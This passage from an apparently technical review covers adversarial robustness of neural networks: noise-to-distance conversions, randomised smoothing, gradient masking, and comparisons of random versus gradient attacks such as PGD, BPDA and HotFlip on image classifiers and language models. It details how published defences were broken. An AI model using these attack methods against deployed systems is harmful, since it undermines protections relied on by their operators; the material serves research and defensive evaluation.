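An adversary may control only part of a layer. The 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues covers this case with the semi-random perturbations mentioned earlier. If the adversary is restricted to a random subspace with k of the n dimensions, the shortest step that changes the label is about √(n/k) times the distance to the boundary. Such a subspace contains, on average, k/n of the gradient's squared length, so the margin changes at only √(k/n) of the full rate.

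With k = n, this is the ordinary worst case, and with k = 1 it is a step in a single random direction. Because of the square root, an adversary confined to a subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a step only ten times as long as in the worst case, which in an image may still be too small to see.

Fawzi and colleagues first proved the rule for flat boundaries, then extended it to boundaries with limited curvature. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. The proof for curved boundaries requires this radius to be at least about 5n/k times the distance from the clean point to the boundary, which is 500 times the distance for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions.

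The condition is so strict because a step inside a small subspace runs mostly parallel to the boundary and travels far before reaching it. With the minimum ball radius, the boundary bends by about a tenth of the original distance over that length. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it. The proof also requires a smooth boundary. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for these networks.

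In those experiments, the researchers drew a random subspace for each of 1,000 images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, first within the subspace and then without restriction. The table shows the ratio of the first length to the second, divided by √(n/k), so 1.00 means the ratio equals √(n/k). The second figure in each cell is the standard deviation.

| Network and dataset | k/n = 1/4 | k/n = 1/16 | k/n = 1/100 |
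|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are all between 1.00 and 1.10, including those for two intermediate subspace sizes. Individual images vary more, particularly on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only eight. How much of the gradient lies in such a small subspace depends heavily on chance.

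An attack can also work in a subspace that isn't random. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of shifted and resized copies of three words, a subspace with 1/228 of the full space's dimensions. The perturbation changed the classifier's answer to "pineapple", though the altered image looked the same as the original.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured the curvature of decision boundaries in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The boundaries curved less within random subspaces than within subspaces of adversarial directions, which helps explain why the √(n/k) rule, which concerns random subspaces, works so well. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial inputs, made the boundaries flatter.

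They also searched for perturbations at right angles to all the earlier ones. For an ordinary network, they found about 50 before the changes became visible. If the scores were exactly linear in the input, a network with ten classes could have at most nine. A flat boundary is therefore a good model for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but it leaves out many other small perturbations that also cause errors.

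### When a mask selects the elements

A noise mask selects individual elements rather than a subspace at a random angle, but the two have similar effects if the gradient g is spread evenly across the elements. An adversary confined to a random 1% of the elements can then use only about a tenth of the gradient's length, so it needs a step about ten times as long to have the same effect.

If a few elements dominate ‖g‖, the result depends on whether the mask includes them. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 elements accounts for half of ‖g‖², and the margin and ‖g‖ both equal 1, so the unrestricted worst-case step has length 1. With a mask of ten elements, the adversary needs a step of 14.1 if the mask misses the sensitive element, but only 1.4 if it includes it. An adversary who could choose the mask would pick just that element and also need a step of 1.4.

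Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the rule by attacking three image classifiers through random sets of pixels, with a new set for each image. They measured the attacks' success as they raised the limit on the perturbation's length. When they multiplied that limit by √p, where p is the share of pixels the attacker controls, the success curves for different values of p nearly coincided. Their derivation holds on average over random sets, so it may not hold for a particular set.

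Another experiment limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. Multiplying this limit by p made the curves line up. This case is closer to hardware that caps each activation. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the pixel values.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes an attack called SimBA that succeeded on ImageNet more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000, or about 1%. According to the √(n/k) rule, that restriction makes the shortest successful step only about 9.5 times as long.

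For a given mask, the advantage of choosing the worst values over drawing them at random generally grows with the number of elements in the mask. If g is evenly spread, a worst-case perturbation moves the margin √(pn) times as far as typical Gaussian noise of the same length on the same elements. In a layer of 4,096 elements, that is 64 times as far when every element is disturbed, 6.4 times when 1% are, and about the same distance when only one element is. Tests with very sparse noise therefore come closer to the worst case for their own mask, although a different mask may be far more damaging.

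### From an error rate to a distance

The flip probability formula in the previous section starts from the margin and gives an error rate. Ford and colleagues run it in the other direction. For noise on every element,

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the share of noisy runs in which the network gets this input wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1%, it is −2.33.

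This formula gives the distance of 0.23 in Ford and colleagues' earlier example, where σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%. With 3,072 elements, the typical noise length is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. With only three elements, the noise length would be 0.17. The number of elements affects the length of the noise but does not appear in the formula for the distance.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Distance if σ = 0.1 |
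|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75σ | 0.48 |

Lowering the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. A network can therefore become extremely reliable under noise and still have errors nearby. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

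For masked noise, σ√p replaces σ:

distance = −σ√p × Φ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 on a quarter of the elements causes a 1% error rate, the nearest error in the full layer is about 0.12 away, half the previous distance, because less noise caused the same number of errors. An adversary who can change only the elements in the mask needs a step twice as long, or 0.23.

Like the σ√p rule, this conversion can fail if a few elements dominate. In the example with one sensitive element, where p = 0.01 and σ = 5, the conversion gives a distance of about 1.25 when the true distance is 1, and 1.4 when the true distance is 2.

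The formula also applies to one input at a time. In the earlier dataset, a third of the inputs are at distance 0.5 from an error, a third at 1 and a third at 2. Their average error rate is 6% at σ√p = 0.5, which converts to a distance of 0.78, and 29% at σ√p = 2, which converts to 1.1. The tester could not learn from either figure that a third of the inputs have an error at 0.5. It is better to convert each input's error rate separately and report the distribution of distances.

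Estimating the distance to the decision boundary from the error rate μ requires many noise draws per input. If none of 1,000 draws causes an error, μ is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the distance is at least 2.75σ if the boundary is flat. More draws at the same σ raise this bound slowly, so it is usually easier to increase σ until some errors appear.

### How well the conversion works

To test the conversion, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which noise caused errors 1% of the time on each test image. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient while keeping the perturbation within a length limit. They tested ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, versions trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

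Most results were close to the line distance = 2.33σ. Small adversarial perturbations are therefore about as common as we would expect from the networks' errors in noise, and we don't need an unusual boundary shape to explain them. However, each plotted point is the median of a group of 50 images, so individual images may lie further from the line. PGD can also miss the nearest error, which makes the measured distance longer than the true one.

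The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with its nearest errors further away than its results in noise predicted. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the tolerable σ and the distance to the nearest error, but training on noisy images increased σ more and the distance less. A tester who compared the two methods by noise alone would underestimate the benefit of adversarial training.

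On MNIST, an adversarially trained network withstood small deliberate changes better than an ordinary one but was less accurate in noise of σ = 0.3 (78.2% compared with 96.9%). Earlier work had found that this network learned to apply a threshold to its inputs, which removes small changes completely, but larger noise can push many pixels across the threshold. The network's scores therefore respond very differently to small and large disturbances, which breaks the straight-line assumption.

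The conversion can also mislead if the tester counts only one kind of error. On an ImageNet picture of a panda, noise of σ = 0.08 produced the answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula gives a distance of 0.25 to the nearest such error, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. But an attack allowed to target any class found an error at 0.024, where the answer was "indri", a kind of lemur.

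Counting every wrong answer avoids that mistake but can introduce a smaller one. The formula assumes a single boundary, so it gives too short a distance when the errors come from several. Suppose nine wrong classes each have a flat boundary 0.23 away, in nine perpendicular directions. Noise of σ = 0.1 then causes errors 8.6% of the time, and the formula gives a distance of 0.14 instead of 0.23.

### A bound for boundaries of any shape

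The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for error sets of any shape. If noise around a clean point causes errors at a rate μ below 50%, then at least half of the noisy points lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the noisy points as far from errors as possible. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the network classifies 99% of the noisy points correctly, but at least half of them are within 0.23 of an error.

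The bound limits how far noisy points can be from the nearest error, but not how far the clean image can be. Suppose a network with 3,072 inputs is wrong only at points more than 5.71 away from a clean image. Noise of σ = 0.1 exceeds that distance 1% of the time. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image, so it is only about 0.17 from an error. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the flat-boundary formula gives.

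The inequality rules out a network that makes many errors in noise but whose noisy inputs are safe from small worst-case changes. Ford and colleagues compared five networks against the bound, using a PGD search from each of 1,000 noisy copies of each image. All five were already close to it. For the CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training moved noisy images further from errors mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

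The inequality also holds for activations if the noise is independent and has the same σ on every element. If the mask is fixed, the inequality applies to changes within the selected elements, using the error rate for that mask.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee against worst-case perturbations, but only for a modified classifier. In randomised smoothing, the operator runs many noisy copies of each input through the network and uses the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of this smoothed classifier stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

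R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂))

Here P₁ is the probability of the most common answer under noise, and P₂ is the probability of the second most common. With two classes and an error rate μ, the formula simplifies to −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as in the conversion, which gives 0.23 when σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%. This is a guaranteed radius for the smoothed classifier whatever the shape of the boundary, but for the original network it is an estimate that depends on that shape.

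The proof finds the worst possible boundary. Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all classifiers with the same P₁, the one whose P₁ falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if one knows only how often each answer occurs.

Suppose a tiny pocket of errors lies 0.01 from the clean input. An attacker who moves the input there fools the original network, but the smoothed classifier's answer doesn't change, because hardly any of the noisy copies land in the pocket.

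The operator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if every copy gets the same answer, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only 3.8σ, and 1,000 copies can certify only 2.5σ.

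They also trained the networks on noisy images, because an ordinary network does poorly on noise it wasn't trained on. The table shows the ImageNet results for the best σ at each radius.

| Guaranteed radius | σ | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Share of images both correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

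The guarantees are small compared with the noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a full-size ImageNet input has a length of about 194, while a perturbation of length 1 is just enough to change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum.

An ordinary noise test provides no such guarantee, even with the same σ and the same error rate, because the owner usually runs the network once per input without noise, and the theorem doesn't cover that. For the guarantee to apply, the owner would have to run the network on each input several times with noise and take the most common answer.

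The guarantee also applies only where the noise enters. Smoothing at a hidden layer protects against changes to that layer's activations, but not against disturbances in later layers. Extending the guarantee to the input requires dividing the radius by the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch a change. Layer 1 of the small classifier can stretch a change by a factor of up to √3, so a radius of 0.23 there covers input changes of up to 0.13. Cohen and colleagues note that such limits on stretching tend to be very loose for large networks, which would leave little of the original guarantee. If the noise enters only through a fixed mask, the guarantee covers only the elements in that mask.

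Researchers have placed the noise in several other parts of a system:

- *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds it to the internal code from which a generator produces altered images, so the guarantee covers changes to that code.
- *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) adds it to a model's weights, to certify that a limited amount of further training will not destroy the model's abilities.
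- *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds it to the latent space of image classifiers, which comes closest to the activation noise discussed here. On an easy dataset, accuracy stayed at 100% for every σ from 0.01 to 0.3. On a harder dataset of bird photographs, a standard model generally had larger certified radii than one that first predicts concepts a person can read.

Models that write text need a further step, because two long answers are rarely identical, so there may be no most common answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate classifier to compare the answers. The guarantee depends on an upper limit on that classifier's error rate. The paper also shows that smoothing can work with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss.

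### Evidence from hidden layers

Fawzi, Ford, Godfrey and their colleagues all tested their rules on the inputs of image classifiers. The formulas carry over to a hidden layer if the later layers have a nearly flat boundary around its activations. The activation plateaus described earlier are a reason to doubt that this holds in language models. On a plateau, the margin barely changes at first, so M ÷ ‖g‖ could greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. If the plateau were roughly round, it would resemble the example with errors only beyond 5.71, and the conversion from noise would greatly underestimate that distance.

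Real plateaus extend further in some directions than in others. In experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, perturbations in the most sensitive directions changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as perturbations in the least sensitive ones. This ratio happens to be close to √n for a layer of about 4,000 elements, but it does not test the √n rule, because it compares the sizes of responses rather than distances to an error, and because the least sensitive direction is not a typical random one.

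*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compares how well chosen and random changes to activations correct the errors a Qwen language model makes when multiple-choice questions are reworded. Changing the output of one attention component in a chosen direction corrected 13 of 27 errors, while matched random directions corrected none in 108 attempts. In a second set of questions, moving the activations back towards those for the original wording corrected 16 of 37 errors, while random directions corrected none in 148 attempts. These experiments tested repairs rather than attacks, but they show that a random direction rarely has the same effect as a well-chosen one.

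*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found similar evidence for text inputs. It compared HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, with random replacements at the same positions. HotFlip increased the loss more than random replacement did in all six language models, with either 5% or 30% of tokens replaced. In GPT-2, with 30% replaced, it also moved the internal activations further from their clean state. Because tokens are discrete, this comparison cannot give a distance to compare with √n.

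The procedure Ford and colleagues used on images would test this directly. For each input, the tester would find the σ that flips 1% of predictions at the chosen layer, search for the error nearest the clean activations, and compare its distance with 2.33σ. If the error is much closer than 2.33σ, the noise result makes the layer look safer than it is. If the nearest error found is much farther away, the layer may have a broad plateau, or the search may have missed a closer error.

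## When noise results predict adversarial robustness

A noise test is a reasonably good proxy for adversarial robustness in ordinary image classifiers with nearly flat decision boundaries, and it takes much less computation than a thorough attack. It is unreliable for networks modified to make them more robust, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

### Rank agreement

To choose between networks, a tester only needs the noise test to rank them in the same order as a strong attack would, even if it doesn't give the exact distance to the nearest error. A simple measure of this agreement is the share of network pairs in which both tests favour the same network. Guessing would give 50% on average.

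If every decision boundary were flat, the noise and adversarial tests would always rank networks the same way, because the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times the σ at which noise causes errors 1% of the time. A change to a network is sure to keep its rank the same in both tests only if it changes that distance and σ by the same factor.

Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, found poor agreement between noise results and adversarial robustness. They simulated image classifiers running on analog crossbars, which multiply numbers by passing currents through a grid of memory devices. The currents are imprecise, so every layer's output contains errors. The table shows three versions of one CIFAR-10 network. The attack, PGD on exact digital hardware, could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale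 from 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy lost to crossbar errors | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 points | about 0% |
| Adversarial, with pixel changes up to 2 | 8.6 points | 16% |
| Adversarial, with pixel changes up to 6 | 6.0 points | 38% |

The two tests rank only one of the three pairs of networks in the same order. A tester who chose the network that lost the least accuracy to internal errors would pick the one with no adversarial robustness. Ranking the networks by their remaining accuracy on the crossbar (87%, 76% and 69%) is even worse, because it exactly reverses their order under attack.

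The pattern held on average across four architectures. On the larger of two crossbars, ordinary networks lost 6.4 points and adversarially trained ones lost 10.3. Tao and colleagues found that the later layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to noise and had smaller layer cushions. One of their measurements is weak evidence because the difference was small. The average interlayer cushion between the last two convolutional layers was 0.133 for an ordinary network and 0.130 for an adversarially trained one.

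Where crossbar errors enter the network probably matters more for predicting adversarial robustness than the fact that they are not Gaussian. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more tolerant of noise on the input. An attack on the input passes through every layer, so training can make the early layers suppress it while the later layers become more sensitive to errors that start inside the network. A test that adds noise to activations is therefore best treated as a proxy for attacks at the same layer, and it may rank networks wrongly for attacks on the input.

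### Why training on the test noise breaks the ranking

Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, training on noisy images raised the tolerable σ more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance to the nearest error less. A network trained on noise can therefore do better than an adversarially trained one on a noise test but worse under attack.

A network trained on noise can handle noise well and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack, because the training mainly corrects errors that random samples reach. A narrow region of errors close to the clean image may take up so small a share of the noise distribution that training samples rarely land in it. An attacker can still find that region by following the gradient.

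A network can also adapt to the exact form of the noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy images and tested it at five levels of Gaussian noise. Its average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary classifier. When the noisy images were then JPEG-compressed, which made changes that are hard to see, accuracy fell to 40.3% for the noise-trained network and 36.6% for the ordinary one, reducing the advantage from 27 points to 4. The noise-trained network was also less accurate than the ordinary one on images with simulated fog (54% compared with 60%).

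Training on noise can still protect against adversarial attacks. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports 96.5% accuracy under attack for a noise-trained classifier on an idealised image task, but notes that a similar defence had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A good noise score after such training may therefore reflect some adversarial robustness, but the usual conversion from score to distance no longer applies.

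### Good noise results without adversarial robustness

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) describes a band-limited network that withstood Gaussian noise but not gradient-based attacks. Each convolutional layer compresses its data by discarding part of the frequency range. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked the network on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small change to the input that causes an error.

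This counterexample shows that a good noise result does not guarantee safety from attacks. It is weaker evidence against using noise to rank networks, because with the √n gap, the distance to the nearest error could have grown as much as the tolerable σ and still been too short to offer useful protection.

Dziedzic and Krishnan tested defences against attacks that had reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to zero. They disturbed the attacked images slightly before classifying them, using Gaussian noise, uniform noise or one of several kinds of compression. Each method restored accuracy to about 85%. On ImageNet, accuracy recovered to about 70%. The size of the disturbance mattered much more than its type.

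These defences work because the attack stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary, so a small disturbance can move the image back. But if the boundary were flat, Gaussian noise could return an image to the correct side at most half the time. A recovery rate of 85% suggests that the errors lie in thin or strongly curved regions. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that the curvature of the network's outputs was about ten times as high at adversarial images as at the originals. The flat model can therefore predict the distance to an error accurately even if it is a poor description of the area around that error.

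The protection largely disappears if the attacker expects a disturbance and moves the image further past the boundary. In one experiment, the attacker assumed that the defender would add Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and took a single step to allow for it. The same images also defeated other defences:

| Defence | Accuracy on these images |
|---|---|
| Frequency compression | 3% |
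| Reduced colour depth | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 24% |
| Uniform noise | 39% |
| Laplace noise | 47% |

With unlimited steps, the attacker could reduce accuracy to zero. In a separate test, frequency compression kept accuracy as high as 50% when the attacker ignored it, but accuracy fell to zero when the attacker took it into account.

Ranking defences by how they perform against attacks that ignore them may be misleading. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, applied six attacks to VGG-19 and found that noise on the input protected the network better than noise on its weights. But they built the adversarial images for the unprotected network, so the comparison mostly shows how well each kind of noise disrupts an existing attack.

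### Noise on every activation

Dhillon and colleagues tested activation noise as a baseline for their pruning defence. They added Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation to every activation of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, without retraining it. The attacker averaged the gradient over many noisy runs, then changed every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increased the loss. The noise gave no protection, and accuracy fell quickly as the noise or the attack grew stronger. Noise that scaled the activations gave no protection either.

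This negative result is convincing because the attack was weak. A defence that fails against one gradient step is very unlikely to withstand an attack that takes many. Preble and colleagues did find that their noisy networks became more robust, but they retrained the later layers with the noise present, so their results don't contradict this one.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that training with noise was essential. When they added noise to a network's weights only at test time, σ = 0.01 had no benefit and σ = 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained with σ = 0.07 became more robust but lost some accuracy on clean images. The strongest noise-based defence they tested was RobustNet, an existing method that adds noise before every convolutional layer during both training and use.

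### Matching the size of the noise

Tao and colleagues asked whether Gaussian noise could reproduce the effects of crossbar errors on adversarial robustness. They measured the errors at each layer, then added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to networks running on exact hardware. In a second version, they also matched the mean. All the networks had undergone mild adversarial training, and the attacker did not know about the crossbar or the noise.

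Under strong attacks, the crossbar raised accuracy because the adversarial images no longer fitted the network exactly. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the smaller crossbar and 11.6 on the larger one, compared with at most 3.7 and 4.8 points with matched Gaussian noise. Matching the mean as well made almost no difference. Tao and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise reproduced only about half of the gain.

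Crossbar errors depend on the data and tend to make outputs smaller, whereas the added noise was independent of the data. Two sources of error can therefore have the same mean and spread at every layer and still affect predictions differently. Anyone using Gaussian noise to imitate a device needs to check it against the device.

The gains are also weak evidence of robustness to an informed attacker. Without adversarial training, the smaller crossbar raised the same network's accuracy from 11% to 62% under Square, an attack that changes random patches of an image without using gradients. But the attacker had developed the images on digital hardware. Earlier work cited by Tao and colleagues found that the protection shrank significantly when attackers could use the crossbar.

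### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking if it hides useful gradients from the attack without moving the errors much further from the input. For example, suppose the small classifier rounds its layer 1 activations to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change in an activation then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never moves. The nearest error for the input (1, 2) is still about 0.6 away, as it was without rounding. The attacker can find it by rounding on the forward pass but ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

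In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The gradients were unusable because an operation such as rounding had destroyed them, randomness had made them noisy, or a very long calculation had made them vanish or explode.

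Activation noise makes gradients random, so the gradient from one run may point in a poor direction. Attackers can average it over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. When Dziedzic and Krishnan used ten runs per step against RobustNet, its accuracy was about 10% lower than under an ordinary PGD attack. Using more runs made little further difference. The randomness had hidden part of RobustNet's weakness, but the defence did not fail completely.

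The choice of attack can also change how networks rank. RobustNet did better than an adversarially trained network under the Carlini–Wagner attack but worse under PGD, the attack used in the adversarial training. A fair comparison should therefore test each network against several attacks and use its lowest accuracy.

Stochastic activation pruning shows how hard masking can be to detect. In the original tests by Dhillon and colleagues, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The pruned network kept 76.7% accuracy when the attacker used the pruned network's gradients, but only 50.8% when the attacker used gradients from the unprotected network. An attacker with better information should do at least as well, so the difference was a warning sign. Dhillon and colleagues attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking the pruned network.

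Athalye and colleagues then reported reducing the accuracy of a network defended by stochastic activation pruning to zero. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) identified a mistake in that test. The attackers had not averaged the defence's output over several runs and had pruned too little to compensate. Against the correct version, the attack mostly failed even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then ran the pruned network forwards but took gradients from the unprotected one. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which confirmed that the defence was weak.

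### Using noise to detect masking

Ford and colleagues argue that a noise test can expose gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients. Suppose a defence appears to increase the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 1.0. If the boundary is nearly flat, the σ at which noise causes errors 1% of the time should rise from 0.1 to 0.43. If σ stays at 0.1, the defence has probably hidden the nearby errors instead of removing them.

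Attackers have broken several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, denoising, and random resizing and padding. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise when tested, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on all of them before anyone designed a special attack.

Ford and colleagues chose defences that had already failed, so their experiment is better evidence about whether noise can catch bad defences than about whether it wrongly rejects good ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network passed the test, but the adversarially trained MNIST network described earlier would have failed it, even though it withstood small changes better. The band-limited network did well in noise but was still vulnerable to attack. Every defence therefore still needs to be attacked, and more carefully if it does poorly in noise.

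Random search can also check whether a gradient attack is working. Athalye and colleagues recommend trying 100,000 or more random points within the allowed distance. If any of them cause errors that the gradient attack missed, the attack has failed. With a flat boundary, the best of 100,000 Gaussian draws moves the margin about 4.4 times as far as a typical draw, while a gradient step of the same length moves it 55 times as far on an input with 3,072 elements. Random search should therefore never beat a working gradient attack on an input of that size.

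They list other signs of masking: one large step works better than many small ones, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, or an attack fails even when it can change the image without limit.

### Structured noise

Independent noise perturbs activations equally in all directions, including many in which real input changes rarely move them. The structured noise of Preble and colleagues, described earlier, instead follows the pattern of real changes. To defend against attacks, they computed the noise's covariance from the activation changes that input attacks caused.

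The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with noise in the second convolutional layer. All three kinds of noise had the same average variance. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16% of its range. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Noise | AutoPGD | One gradient step | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 33% | 50% | 75% |
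| Unequal variances, no correlations | 8% | 39% | 71% |
| Equal variances, no correlations | 4% | 35% | 59% |
| None | 0% | 16% | 6% |

Against AutoPGD, most of the benefit came from the correlations between activations. Letting the variance differ between activations added only 4 points. Against Square, even independent noise gave much of the benefit.

The best noise structure depended on the layer. With pixel changes of up to 10%, full-covariance noise was best in the second layer, at 54% accuracy versus 26% for independent noise. In the first layer, uncorrelated noise with unequal variances was best at 56%, versus 49% for full-covariance noise and 50% for independent noise. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks may target individual elements in the first layer and combinations of elements in later layers, but they did not test this.

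Noise based on one gradient attack protected about equally well against the others. Preble and colleagues also replaced the attacks with Gaussian noise on the input and used the covariance of the resulting activation changes. Under AutoPGD, this gave 69% accuracy for small pixel changes, compared with 72% for attack-based noise, and 33% compared with 25% for large ones. The early layers seem to turn unstructured input noise into activation changes that resemble those caused by attacks. Changes such as rotation and motion blur had their own patterns, which rarely transferred.

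Structured noise could make a better test than independent noise. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations. Independent noise has 1/4,096 of its total variance along the margin gradient. If structured noise has 1% of its variance there, it moves the margin 6.4 times as far as independent noise of the same length. A tester could obtain such noise by disturbing inputs and recording the activations, without running an attack.

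The experiments don't show that a noise test would rank networks correctly by adversarial robustness, because they tested structured noise as a defence, on networks that had adapted to it. The noise could also interfere with gradient attacks, so an attack that averages over many draws of the noise would give stronger evidence of robustness. The good results against the Square attack are some reassurance, because Square doesn't need gradients. Adversarial training was still more effective, with 74% accuracy under one PGD attack compared with 57% for structured noise.

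### Changing only how the perturbation is chosen

To learn how much an attacker gains by choosing a perturbation, a tester should keep everything else the same. *How Perturbations Propagate* does this for text by comparing HotFlip with random replacements at the same positions. HotFlip starts with randomly chosen positions in a passage. At each one, it uses the gradient to list 50 replacement tokens likely to increase the model's loss, tries them, and keeps the one that increases it most.

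With up to 30% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's average loss rose from 3.92 to 8.52 with random replacements and to 11.03 with HotFlip replacements. The increase was about 1.5 times as large with HotFlip. Both methods replaced tokens at the same positions, so the difference must come from the choice of replacement.

However, HotFlip could try 50 tokens at each position, while the control had only one. When the attack could try only the gradient's first choice, the loss was 8.91, not much higher than for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it reached 11.65. Most of the advantage therefore came from trying several promising tokens. Testing a third condition, which uses the highest-loss token out of 50 random ones, would separate the effect of the gradient from that of repeated attempts.

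Based on the published losses, all six models rank in the same order under random tokens and HotFlip at 5%. At 30%, the two rankings agree on only 6 of 15 pairs, and on 4 of 6 pairs among the four GPT-2 models, which share a tokenizer and are easier to compare. Some of the agreement at 5% may reflect how well each model predicts clean text. Random changes can therefore be less harmful than chosen ones in every model and still be a poor guide to which model is most vulnerable.

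The same design works for activations. The tester fixes the layer, the mask and the length of the perturbation, then compares one random draw, the worst of 50 random draws, and a gradient attack. If the boundary is flat and all 4,096 elements of a layer can be perturbed, the worst of 50 draws should lower the margin by about 2.2 times as much as a typical draw changes it, and the gradient attack should lower it by 64 times as much. If the gradient attack has a much smaller advantage, the activations could lie on a plateau or something could be masking the gradient.

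### A checklist for using noise as a proxy

Some conditions for using noise as a proxy have stronger evidence than others. Below, "tested" means that experiments support the condition, and "argued" means that it rests on calculations or on results from a different setting.

| Condition | How to check it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is nearly flat | Find the σ that causes 1% errors and see whether the nearest error is about 2.33σ away | Tested on image inputs; only argued for activations |
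| Sensitivity is spread over many elements | Compare error rates across masks and measure how much of ‖g‖² the largest elements hold | Only argued |
| Nobody trained or tuned the network on the test noise | Check how the network was trained and repeat the test with a different disturbance | Tested on image classifiers |
| Random and chosen perturbations have equal length | Use the same layer, mask and length for both | Tested for text with equal numbers of changed tokens; only argued for activations |
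| A strong attack on a sample supports the noise result | Attack about 100 inputs in every network, allow for any defence, and average gradients if the network is random | Tested on image defences, where such attacks overturned earlier results |

A sample of 100 inputs measures accuracy under attack to within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a defence has failed badly, but distinguishing two networks of similar robustness takes more inputs.

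## Noise as an attack: hardware faults, tampered models and weakened refusals

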